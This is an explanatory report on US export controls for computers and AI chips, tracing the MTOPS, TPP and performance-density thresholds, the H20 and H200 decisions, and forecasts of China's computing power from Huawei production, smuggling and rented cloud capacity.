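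By then the government was using only half of the Stanford method. Before each change, Congress required the president to report on the foreign availability of computers up to the new limit, their military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO found that the reports from 2000 covered only some of the military uses and did not explain how any of them would affect security. In practice the government set the limit according to the market and no longer considered the upper bound, which had also become harder to find. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, still considered controls viable, though much weaker. They had trouble finding uses that were extremely important, within the reach of a country of concern, and impossible on computers that anyone could buy.

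### Why the government gave up MTOPS

GAO objected that MTOPS depended on a processor's clock rate and left out how fast a computer fetched data from memory and how well its parts were connected. The measure also couldn't account for clusters. A Commerce Department advisory committee examined three alternatives, but none solved the clustering problem.

In 2001 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that no single number could measure a computer system's performance and that the controls should end. President Clinton had also favoured ending them, but the law required him to keep them. Defenders of MTOPS replied that it gave officials and companies a common scale for every type of computer, and that an imperfect measure was better than none.

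In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted a replacement metric. It counts additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, in units called weighted teraflops. The United States had switched to it by June 2006, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

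Speed in 64-bit arithmetic is a poor measure for ranking AI chips. In Del Sozzo et al.'s comparison of the best GPUs of 2025, AMD's is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's in 64-bit arithmetic but only 1.12 times as fast in 16-bit. Officials who wanted to control AI chips needed a measure that also counted arithmetic on shorter numbers.

### TPP and the rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, introduced its first limits on AI chips in October 2022. They use the measure now called TPP:

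TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do each second, in trillions. Each of these operations consists of a multiplication and an addition, so doubling the number gives the usual speed in operations per second. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The rules count a chip's highest-scoring number format and exclude sparsity, which would otherwise double the H100's score.

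Under the 2022 rule, exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, so the limit was just low enough to cover it. The data-exchange condition partly addressed the clustering problem, because large models are harder to train on chips that exchange data slowly.

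But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by designing chips that didn't meet one of them. It made the A800 and H800 for China, which were nearly identical to the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The H800 kept the H100's TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly trained models on a few thousand H800s and wrote software that made up for much of the slower communication.

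### Performance density and the rule of October 2023

A year later the Bureau removed the data-exchange condition, having concluded that chips like the H800 were nearly as good for training AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the new rule works. Officials probably also wanted to control slower datacentre chips, which Chinese companies could use in larger numbers. A flat limit of 1,600 TPP would have done this, but it would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued products. The Bureau therefore added a second measure:

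performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor's silicon in square millimetres

The area includes only silicon made with modern transistors, roughly the 16 nm process and later, and excludes the memory stacks. High density usually means the chip was made with an advanced process. The table gives the limits for datacentre chips.

| Requirement for export to China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
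| Full licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Full licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Expedited licence | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Expedited licence | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

CSET's 2023 account already lists all of these limits, although Del Sozzo et al. attribute them to a January 2025 rule. Gaming chips need at most an expedited licence, and only if their TPP is 4,800 or more.

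The density limit prevents designers from avoiding the TPP limit by making smaller chips. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4. A chip with a quarter of the silicon and a quarter of the speed would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4 and it would need a full licence. Putting several slow chips on one circuit board doesn't avoid the limit either, because the exporter has to add up their performance. But exporters don't have to add up performance across boards, so a buyer can still link many boards that each fall below the limits.

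The rule also extended the controls from China and Macau to 43 more countries, and to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they operate. Chip factories must investigate an order further if the design has more than 50 billion transistors and uses high-bandwidth memory.

### The H20 and memory bandwidth

Nvidia responded with the H20, which uses the same silicon as the H100 with much of its computing capacity disabled.

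| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 8-bit numbers, trillion operations a second | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 3,350 | 4,000 |

The H20 was just below the limits of 2,400 TPP and 3.2 density, so it needed no licence under these criteria. By the official measure, it has 15% of an H100's performance. But it reads its memory 19% faster than an H100 does, and neither TPP nor performance density includes memory.

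Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a model. Suppose a model's parameters take up 70 gigabytes and a chip must read all of them to produce each token for a single user. The H100 can read them at most 48 times a second and the H20 at most 57, so the H20 would be faster despite being slower at arithmetic. The H20 is much slower when arithmetic is the limit, as in training or in serving many users at once. TPP was therefore a reasonable measure for limiting training but a poor one for limiting inference.

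In December 2024 the Bureau added a limit on high-bandwidth memory. Exporting memory requires a licence if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of the memory package. According to Del Sozzo et al., this generally allows exports of the older HBM2 standard and restricts HBM2e and everything newer. The limit doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so it didn't restrict the H20. It mainly affects Chinese companies that need memory for their own AI chips. Chinese memory makers were already producing HBM2 and planned to ship HBM3 by 2026.

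### Case-by-case review from January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect in January 2026, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

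The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, is much closer to both limits. The Bureau appears to have set the limits just above the fastest chip it meant to allow.

The new rule corrects two earlier weaknesses by including memory bandwidth and requiring a chip to be below both limits to qualify. In 2022, being below either limit was enough to avoid the controls. The policy also covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20.

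Exporters must meet other conditions, including a cap on volume. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each batch to confirm the chips' specifications. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The easier review applies only to shipments from the United States. For chips shipped from elsewhere, or sold to Chinese companies' operations abroad, officials still refuse applications by default. The Bureau expected the change to lead to about 100 more licence applications a year.

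### What progress does to a fixed limit

If a limit stays fixed, the gap between the best chip and the best exportable one widens at the pace of chip progress. With Del Sozzo et al.'s doubling time of 1.43 years for 16-bit speed, the gap grows by a factor of 2^(3 ÷ 1.43) ≈ 4.3 in three years and 11.3 in five. TPP has grown at a similar pace. Nvidia's B300 (2025) has a TPP of about 56,000, which is 3.5 times that of the H100 (2022) and 11.2 times that of the A100 (2020). At the slower rate of 36% a year that Rahman found, the gap grows by a factor of only 2.5 in three years.

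Del Sozzo et al. compare the B300 with the best Nvidia chip that China could buy under each set of rules. The last column shows the gap using the B300's 8-bit speed, because its unusually high 4-bit speed inflates its TPP.

| Rules | Best exportable Nvidia chip | Gap in TPP | Gap in 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | H800 | 3.54× | 2.3× |
| October 2023 and later | H20 | 23.6× | 15× |
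| After approval of the H200 | H200 | 3.54× | 2.3× |

The top and bottom rows match because the H800 and H200 both have the H100's peak speed. In 2022 the H800 had the same TPP as the best American chip, so the whole factor of 3.54 comes from progress since then. Tighter rules account for the rest of the factor of 23.6, which is about 6.7.

If the H200 remained the best exportable chip and the trend continued, the gap would grow from 3.54 to about 15 in three years and be back to 23.6 in just under four. A government that approves one generation of chips and then leaves the limit unchanged would therefore return to something like the 2023 policy without making a new decision.

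The gap looks smaller when measured by cost. Del Sozzo et al. calculate that a buyer gets 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar from a B300 as from an H20, but only 2.57 times as much as from an H200. The approval therefore roughly doubled the computing power a Chinese company could buy with a given budget. These figures are less certain than the gaps in speed because Del Sozzo et al. estimated the price of a single B300 from the prices of larger systems.

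All of these gaps hold only if the controls work and no company outside US control sells a comparable chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C is only slightly slower than the H200, so the best chip available in China was never 23.6 times slower than the B300. But Huawei can't make chips in comparable volume. Del Sozzo et al. cite an estimate that its production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% by 2027.

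### When ordinary processors reach the limit

A fixed limit also begins to cover products that nobody meant to control. A later CSET analysis of more than 900 AI chip products found this happening with CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer and server. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to need an expedited licence for export to China. Tesla's D1 chip and three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors might need a full one. The Bureau probably did not intend this, since it left CPUs off its list of chip types covered by the AI controls.

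CPUs are reaching the limits because designers have started adding circuits for multiplying matrices, which speed up AI work. These circuits let a server run an AI model without sending data back and forth to a separate chip. Alibaba's cloud business has advertised Intel's Xeon CPUs as an alternative to AI chips for running models.

CPU makers rarely publish the speed needed to calculate TPP, so CSET worked it out:

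TPP = operations per core per cycle × number of cores × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000 × bit length

A 64-core processor that does 2,048 8-bit operations per core in each cycle has a TPP of 3,146 at 3 GHz, and at typical densities it needs an expedited licence. At 2 GHz its TPP is 2,097, so it needs no licence unless its silicon is unusually compact. Most CPUs have both a base speed and a higher boost speed, and when CSET wrote, the Bureau had not said which one to use. Whether the same processor was controlled could therefore depend on which speed the exporter used.

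The Bureau could exempt CPUs, but Chinese companies could then run models on them and save their scarce AI chips for training. If the Bureau keeps controlling CPUs, Intel and AMD can disable the matrix circuits in versions for China, as Intel has done with features in its desktop processors. Chinese customers may also switch to domestic CPUs because they fear losing access to American ones. Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China, so it could lose substantial revenue.

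CSET recommends that if the Bureau keeps the controls on CPUs, it should publish a standard method for calculating their speed and restrict the licensed designs that companies use to build them. It should also give chip factories a warning sign other than high-bandwidth memory, which very few CPUs use.

The 1990s limits would have had the same problem. By 2004 most new desktop computers had speeds of 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the limit that applied to China in 1996.

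### Fixed, indexed and regularly reviewed limits

A fixed limit is simple for exporters to follow, and as chips improve, it lets unrestricted buyers' lead over restricted buyers grow without regulators having to change the rule. It makes most sense when the aim is to prevent a use with a known computing requirement. For example, the speed needed to run a particular weapons simulation stays the same when Nvidia releases a faster chip.

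The argument against a fixed performance limit is that it eventually covers ordinary products, costs exporters sales and gives buyers a growing reason to develop their own chips. Del Sozzo et al. doubt that any gap created by export controls will last. They point to Britain's restrictions on textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to stop the industry from spreading to the United States and continental Europe. A modern chip factory is much harder to copy than a loom, but restricted buyers have a similar incentive to develop their own technology.

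The commercial objection seems stronger for chips today than it was for computers. In 2004 China bought about 3% of American exports of computers and components, far below the share of Intel's revenue that came from China in 2023.

**Indexed limits.** A government could instead tie the limit to the best chip on the market, for example by always allowing chips with up to two sevenths of that chip's TPP, which would hold the gap at 3.5. Companies could plan ahead, and officials wouldn't have to defend each increase. But the limit would rise even if the buyer had no other source of faster chips, and manufacturers could raise it by releasing a new product or adding a number format. The B300's 4-bit circuits alone would have raised an indexed TPP limit by 55%, allowing a buyer to get a chip 55% faster at 8-bit training.

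The two January 2026 limits would also need separate indexes. At the trends Del Sozzo et al. measured, TPP would grow 4.3-fold in three years but memory bandwidth only 1.8-fold. If each limit followed its own trend, the TPP limit would rise from 21,000 to about 90,000 and the bandwidth limit from 6,500 to about 12,000 gigabytes a second. If officials raised both limits 4.3-fold, the bandwidth limit would reach about 28,000 gigabytes a second and would soon restrict very little.

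Goodman and colleagues recommended updating both their bounds at least once a year, using an open and repeatable method. They warned that governments otherwise tend to wait until industry pressure has built up. In a 2001 programme description, *High Performance Computers*, the Commerce Department promised reviews every six months until it found a better measure. The Biden administration also expected to update its chip rules every year, according to CSET.

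With a yearly review, the best chip improves by a factor of only about 1.6 between decisions, so a mistake stays fairly small. The record is less encouraging. According to a Commerce Department press release, President Clinton decided in 1993 to reassess the computer controls periodically, yet the limit for China didn't change between January 1996 and July 1999. When officials did change the limits, GAO repeatedly found their reasons inadequate. Scheduling reviews does little if officials can skip them or consider only products already on the market.

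Regular review is still better than a fixed number or an index, provided officials are required to estimate both bounds each time, because the other two don't adjust to what the buyer can already get. An index could serve as a temporary default when a review is late. For AI chips, the lower bound depends on what companies such as Huawei can make and in what quantity. The H200 is close to that bound in speed, which supports allowing its sale, but it is well above the bound in quantity because Huawei can make so few comparable chips.

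The upper bound is harder to find than it was in the 1990s. Goodman and colleagues could list military uses that needed a computer of a certain speed, but an AI developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. A limit on chip speed therefore mostly raises the cost of training a model. By Del Sozzo et al.'s figures, the same peak computing power costs about 2.6 times as much with H200s as with B300s. A well-funded developer could afford that if it could buy enough chips.

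## Forecasting national shares of computing power to decide on chip sales

A buyer can make up for slow chips by buying more of them, so a government that wants to limit a country's total computing power also has to decide how many chips to let the country buy. To decide, the government needs to forecast the country's computing power with and without the sale.

### Adding up a country's computing power

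The forecast is a sum of five terms:

future compute = existing stock + domestic production + legal imports + smuggled chips + rented foreign capacity

The first four terms measure chips inside the country, and the fifth measures computing power that its companies use over the internet, on chips abroad that someone else owns.

Most of the published work is about China, the main target of US controls. The table gives estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents.

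| China's computing power | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China or imported legally | 1.2 million | |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Rented foreign capacity | None | 670,000 to 9 million |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The 1.2 million is calculated from its finding that 300,000 H100-equivalents would be about a quarter of what China had made itself or bought legally. The two rows total about 1.9 million, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide by then.

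Analysts can rarely count a country's AI chips directly, so they mostly add up the chips it acquired in earlier years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a database that does this for each owner, treating Chinese customers as one group. For legal imports, analysts can start from the seller's revenue. China bought almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips between their launch in 2024 and the US restrictions of April 2025. Epoch AI counts these as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Domestic production is harder to estimate because Chinese chipmakers publish little, so analysts have to work from supplies of wafers and memory.

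ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a higher total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, partly because it includes an estimate of rented Western capacity. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, then checked the figure by estimating how much computing China's AI companies need for their work, and got 2.8 million. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second analyst already knew the first result and admits that estimating from demand involves much more guessing.

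### Smuggled chips and rented capacity

Epoch AI estimates smuggling in two ways. One starts from indictments and news investigations about chips that left legitimate supply chains:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects

The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and roughly nine tenths of that comes from two cases. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

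The detection rate matters even more. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, so each detected chip counts as four. It based this figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it allows for rates from 10% to 80%. The estimate changes by a factor of eight across that range.

The second method looks at the black market inside China:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of the trade that goes through sellers

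For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 for the first method. Epoch AI combines the two to get its estimate of 660,000.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI drew heavily on CNAS's method for its own market method, and ChinaTalk used CNAS's number as its starting point for 2025. The evidence for all of these estimates is thin. CNAS (2025) cites individual orders worth over $100 million and one Chinese founder's guess that more than 100,000 H100s were in the country in 2024.

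Trade statistics provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it can't show which chips were in the servers.

Rented capacity is the least certain term. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the 16 million H100-equivalents that the main US cloud companies own, allows for what American AI laboratories rent, and puts Chinese use between 670,000 and 9 million. That range runs from about a third of the computing power inside China to almost five times as much as China has at home. Cloud companies know who their customers are but don't publish the totals. The licence rule of November 2026 for data centres that serve Chinese companies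 came too late to inform any of the decisions below.

### The caps in the AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 applied this kind of accounting to most of the world. It left close allies largely free to buy chips, kept the ban on China, and put a cap on every country in between, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) gives the cap as 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so each country could buy

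790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

At 40% utilisation, that many H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A country that put its whole three-year allocation into one cluster could therefore have trained a model slightly above 10^26 FLOP, the level at which the framework began to control the models themselves. In 2025, such a training run would have been a third the size of the largest known one. If the largest run grows threefold a year, a run of this size will be about 2% of the largest by the end of 2027.

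The cap was a forecast in the sense that a number fixed for three years keeps a country far from the frontier only if the frontier keeps advancing. If chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, companies will sell about 130 million H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, and one country's cap would be 0.04% of that. The cap is set in TPP, so it allows fewer chips as chips improve. It would have covered about 14,000 of Nvidia's B300s.

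Several kinds of sale fell outside the cap. Chips below the performance limits, such as the H20, didn't count. AGORA's copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), includes an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, or about 1,700 H100s. Large companies that met security conditions could apply for their own allocations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes as separate from the host country's. The Bureau called the framework a three-year roadmap but declined to name allocations for future years because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing. Exporters therefore had no allocation figures for planning data centres for the end of the decade.

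Nobody can say how the caps would have worked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the Bureau announced it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce the requirements due to start on 15 May 2025.

Later events show how tight the caps were. In 2025 the United States planned to sell the United Arab Emirates 35,000 GB300s, which comes to about 2 billion TPP, or 2.5 times the cap, though the framework might still have allowed the sale through a company allocation. Megaspeed's imports, however, make a case for the caps. The framework aimed partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, and Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. Under a cap on Malaysia, a buyer of that size could hardly have gone unnoticed.

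### How many chips Huawei can make

The argument over selling AI chips to China depends heavily on what chips China can make itself. Most forecasts use Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, as a stand-in for the whole country. The estimates for 2025 alone differ by a factor of four.

| Source | Huawei AI chips, 2025 | Huawei AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (all Chinese makers) | 200,000 | |
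| People familiar with Huawei's plans, 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Chris McGuire published his analysis at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, just after President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025. To get from chips to computing power, McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, multiplied each company's output by the TPP of its chips. Huawei's 910C has about 80% of an H100's TPP, so 800,000 of them make 640,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia made about 4.5 million chips in 2025, four fifths of them Blackwells. If each Blackwell counts as 3.54 H100s, like the B300, the total is 13.6 million, and

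640,000 ÷ 13.6 million ≈ 4.7%

In the aggressive case, McGuire puts Huawei's share at 5% for 2025, 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027. In the median case, it starts below 3% and falls to 1%. The share falls even though Huawei's output grows fivefold in both cases, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. By McGuire's reading of the two companies' published plans, Nvidia's best chip will be 17 times as fast as Huawei's by late 2027.

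These percentages depend on the measure. TPP reflects Blackwell's fast 4-bit arithmetic, which Huawei's 2025 chips lacked. If each Blackwell is instead counted as 2.3 H100s, based on its 8-bit speed, Huawei's share for 2025 is about 7%.

McGuire called 800,000 chips twice the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had estimated 805,000 for the same year, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. If these estimates are right, US officials were too low by a factor of four. McGuire's main conclusion still holds, because he also tested it against the high number. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, which gives Huawei just under 4%, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

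**Yield.** Some of the disagreement comes from how many working chips a Chinese factory gets from a wafer. Huawei's supplier SMIC makes them on a process similar to the one TSMC used for the A100 in 2020, and SemiAnalysis describes its yields as poor. If defects fall at random on the wafer,

share of dies that work = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area)

With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a number chosen only for illustration, 26% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has dies of about 400 square millimetres, and 45% of them would work. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei made them smaller. The smaller dies also make the chip slower, and a 950 has roughly half the speed of an H100.

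**Stockpiled parts.** Many of the AI chips Huawei sold in 2025 relied on stockpiled foreign parts. TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US rules. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so that was enough for about 1.5 million chips. Chinese firms also bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the US restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this was enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Counting every chip Huawei can assemble therefore gives a much higher number than counting only those that Chinese factories can make from start to finish. The higher number is right for a single year, but not for the years after the stockpile runs out.

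**Memory.** A count of dies can also overstate chip production, because finished chips need memory. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could get 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of memory. That estimate is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 units, unless the lower one leaves out most of the stockpile. In Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, much depends on where the memory comes from.

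| Chip | Source of memory | Units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China. At half an H100 each, they add up to 120,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.5% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei's growth depends mostly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028.

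Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei limited to Chinese HBM into two factors:

gap in output = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte of memory

This is 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 in 2026 and 11 × 9 ≈ 100 in 2028. Chinese memory makers catch up quickly in this forecast, but Huawei's chips provide so much less computing power per gigabyte that its output stays around 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

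The gap is smaller for running models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, under the same limits, will produce 1.4% as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2% as much in 2028. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI guesses, it offers as much bandwidth per dollar as a B300. Chinese companies seem to be choosing uses that suit the chips. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference, not training. That would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek's schedule depends on Huawei's production.

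### The H20 in 2025

In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, urged the government to stop the shipment. It argued that the order would more than double the number of H20s in China and that Huawei couldn't replace them, since its stockpiles might be enough for only about a million 910Cs. It also pointed out that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 for China used factory capacity that could have made chips for an American customer.

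US regulations already contain a test for this kind of dispute. A control counts as ineffective if a buyer can get a comparable product from a non-US source in sufficient quantity. The test resembles the lower bound that Goodman and colleagues proposed for computers in 1995. The Institute for Progress thought the 910C clearly failed the test on quantity, and even the high production figures above support that.

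How much computing power the H20s would have added depends on the measure. The H20 is much slower than an H100 at arithmetic but slightly faster at reading memory, so the order equaled only about 195,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but 1.55 million in memory bandwidth. The Institute for Progress called the order six times as large as xAI's Colossus, which is true of the number of chips, but the two were about equal in arithmetic speed. The sale would therefore have added much more to a forecast of China's ability to run models than to a forecast of its ability to train them.

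Nvidia and its supporters argue that Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips will buy Huawei's, adapt their software to them and have less reason to come back. Jensen Huang has called the shift to Huawei's chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Nvidia also had a lot to lose, since 20% to 25% of its revenue came from China before the export controls.

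In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence to sell the H20 to China. It relented in July, but sales did not recover. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, and Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

The three months in between showed that the terms of the national sum affect one another. While the H20 was off the market, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips, by the Financial Times' count. Epoch AI takes that to be about 44,000 H100-equivalents, with many Blackwells among them, which no Chinese company could buy legally. A forecast of what a ban achieves should therefore subtract the extra smuggling it causes:

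effect of a sale = chips sold − smuggling, renting and domestic production that the sale replaces

### The H200 from December 2025

The same argument came up again over the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20. McGuire says the administration approved sales of it to China partly because it worried that Huawei was becoming a real competitor, which would make the controls less useful. He forecast that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. That looks cautious compared with Epoch AI's later figures, in which Huawei would make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it relied on Chinese memory.

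The January 2026 rule capped sales of each product to China at half the quantity that goes to US customers. Saif Khan estimates that this would permit sales of about two million chips, which implies that US customers would buy about four million. Because the cap applies to units of each product separately, it doesn't limit China to half of US computing power or to any other fixed share. Two million H200s would provide about 9% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. If US customers move on to newer chips, the permitted number of older chips stops growing, regardless of China's needs or Huawei's output.

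China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei would add roughly 880,000 in 2026, and smuggling would add roughly 480,000 more if it continued at its 2025 rate.

| End of 2026, millions of H100-equivalents | Without H200s | With 2 million H200s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in China only | 3.2 | 5.2 | 62% |
| Plus 0.67 million rented abroad | 3.9 | 5.9 | 51% |
| Plus 9 million rented abroad | 12.2 | 14.2 | 16% |

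The sale would have increased China's computing power by between a sixth and nearly two thirds, and almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about how much computing power China rents. Officials who spent their time on Huawei's yields were working on a smaller uncertainty. Still, policymakers can't treat chips in China and chips abroad as interchangeable, because the United States can cut off access to rented chips but can't take back H200s it has allowed to be sold.

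The sale probably wouldn't have slowed Huawei down much in the short run. Memory and yield constraints keep Huawei from making enough 910Cs to meet Chinese demand, so competition would have been unlikely to reduce its output. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was never money but the bans on advanced chips, which also suggests that Chinese buyers would have bought both the imported chips and Huawei's.

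The case for substitution is stronger for software. Nvidia's advantage rests partly on CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, and Huawei's equivalent is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they could get them. When they can't, they have to fix Huawei's software themselves, and each fix makes later Ascend chips easier to use. Nobody has measured how fast this happens, so the forecasts discuss the effect but don't quantify it.

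The volume question hardly mattered in 2026. American regulators require Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while the Chinese government has told the country's technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware. A buyer can't meet both demands, and by November Nvidia had stopped shipping. The company had already described itself in its annual report as "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market, and it assumed no revenue from that market in its outlook.

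This outcome is awkward for both camps. McGuire had written that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips, but when the US approved the sale of a much better chip, Beijing restricted that too. Those who wanted to protect Nvidia's market in China got the sale approved, but that market kept shrinking. Bernstein, an investment research firm, expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years, partly because of US restrictions and partly because China wants its own suppliers to cover up to 80% of demand. A forecast based only on American policy would have missed the effect of China's push for domestic supply.

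### What customs records and satellite images show

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a database that uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

The Chinese figure is consistent with the calculation at the start of this section, which gave 9% at the end of 2025. It doesn't contradict McGuire's much lower percentages, because those compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's and leave out China's imports. But a cumulative share doesn't measure how much China is adding now. If Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, smugglers bring in 480,000 and few H200s arrive, China will add about 1.4 million. That is 4% of the roughly 33 million the world will buy that year, so China's share of the total should be falling.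 Other Chinese chipmakers would raise that 4% a little. McGuire calculates that 300,000 chips from Cambricon, one of Huawei's competitors, would equal about 12% of Huawei's output in 2025.

Customs records also don't show who uses a chip after it crosses a border, and the forecasts are weakest on the same point. A GPU in Malaysia or Texas counts toward the total for Malaysia or the United States even if a company in Beijing rents it.

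Satellite images test another part of the forecast, whether Huawei's chips are really in use in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a data centre Huawei is building in Inner Mongolia. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025 with an estimated 19,000 H100-equivalents. By August 2026, three buildings had 81,000, which is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

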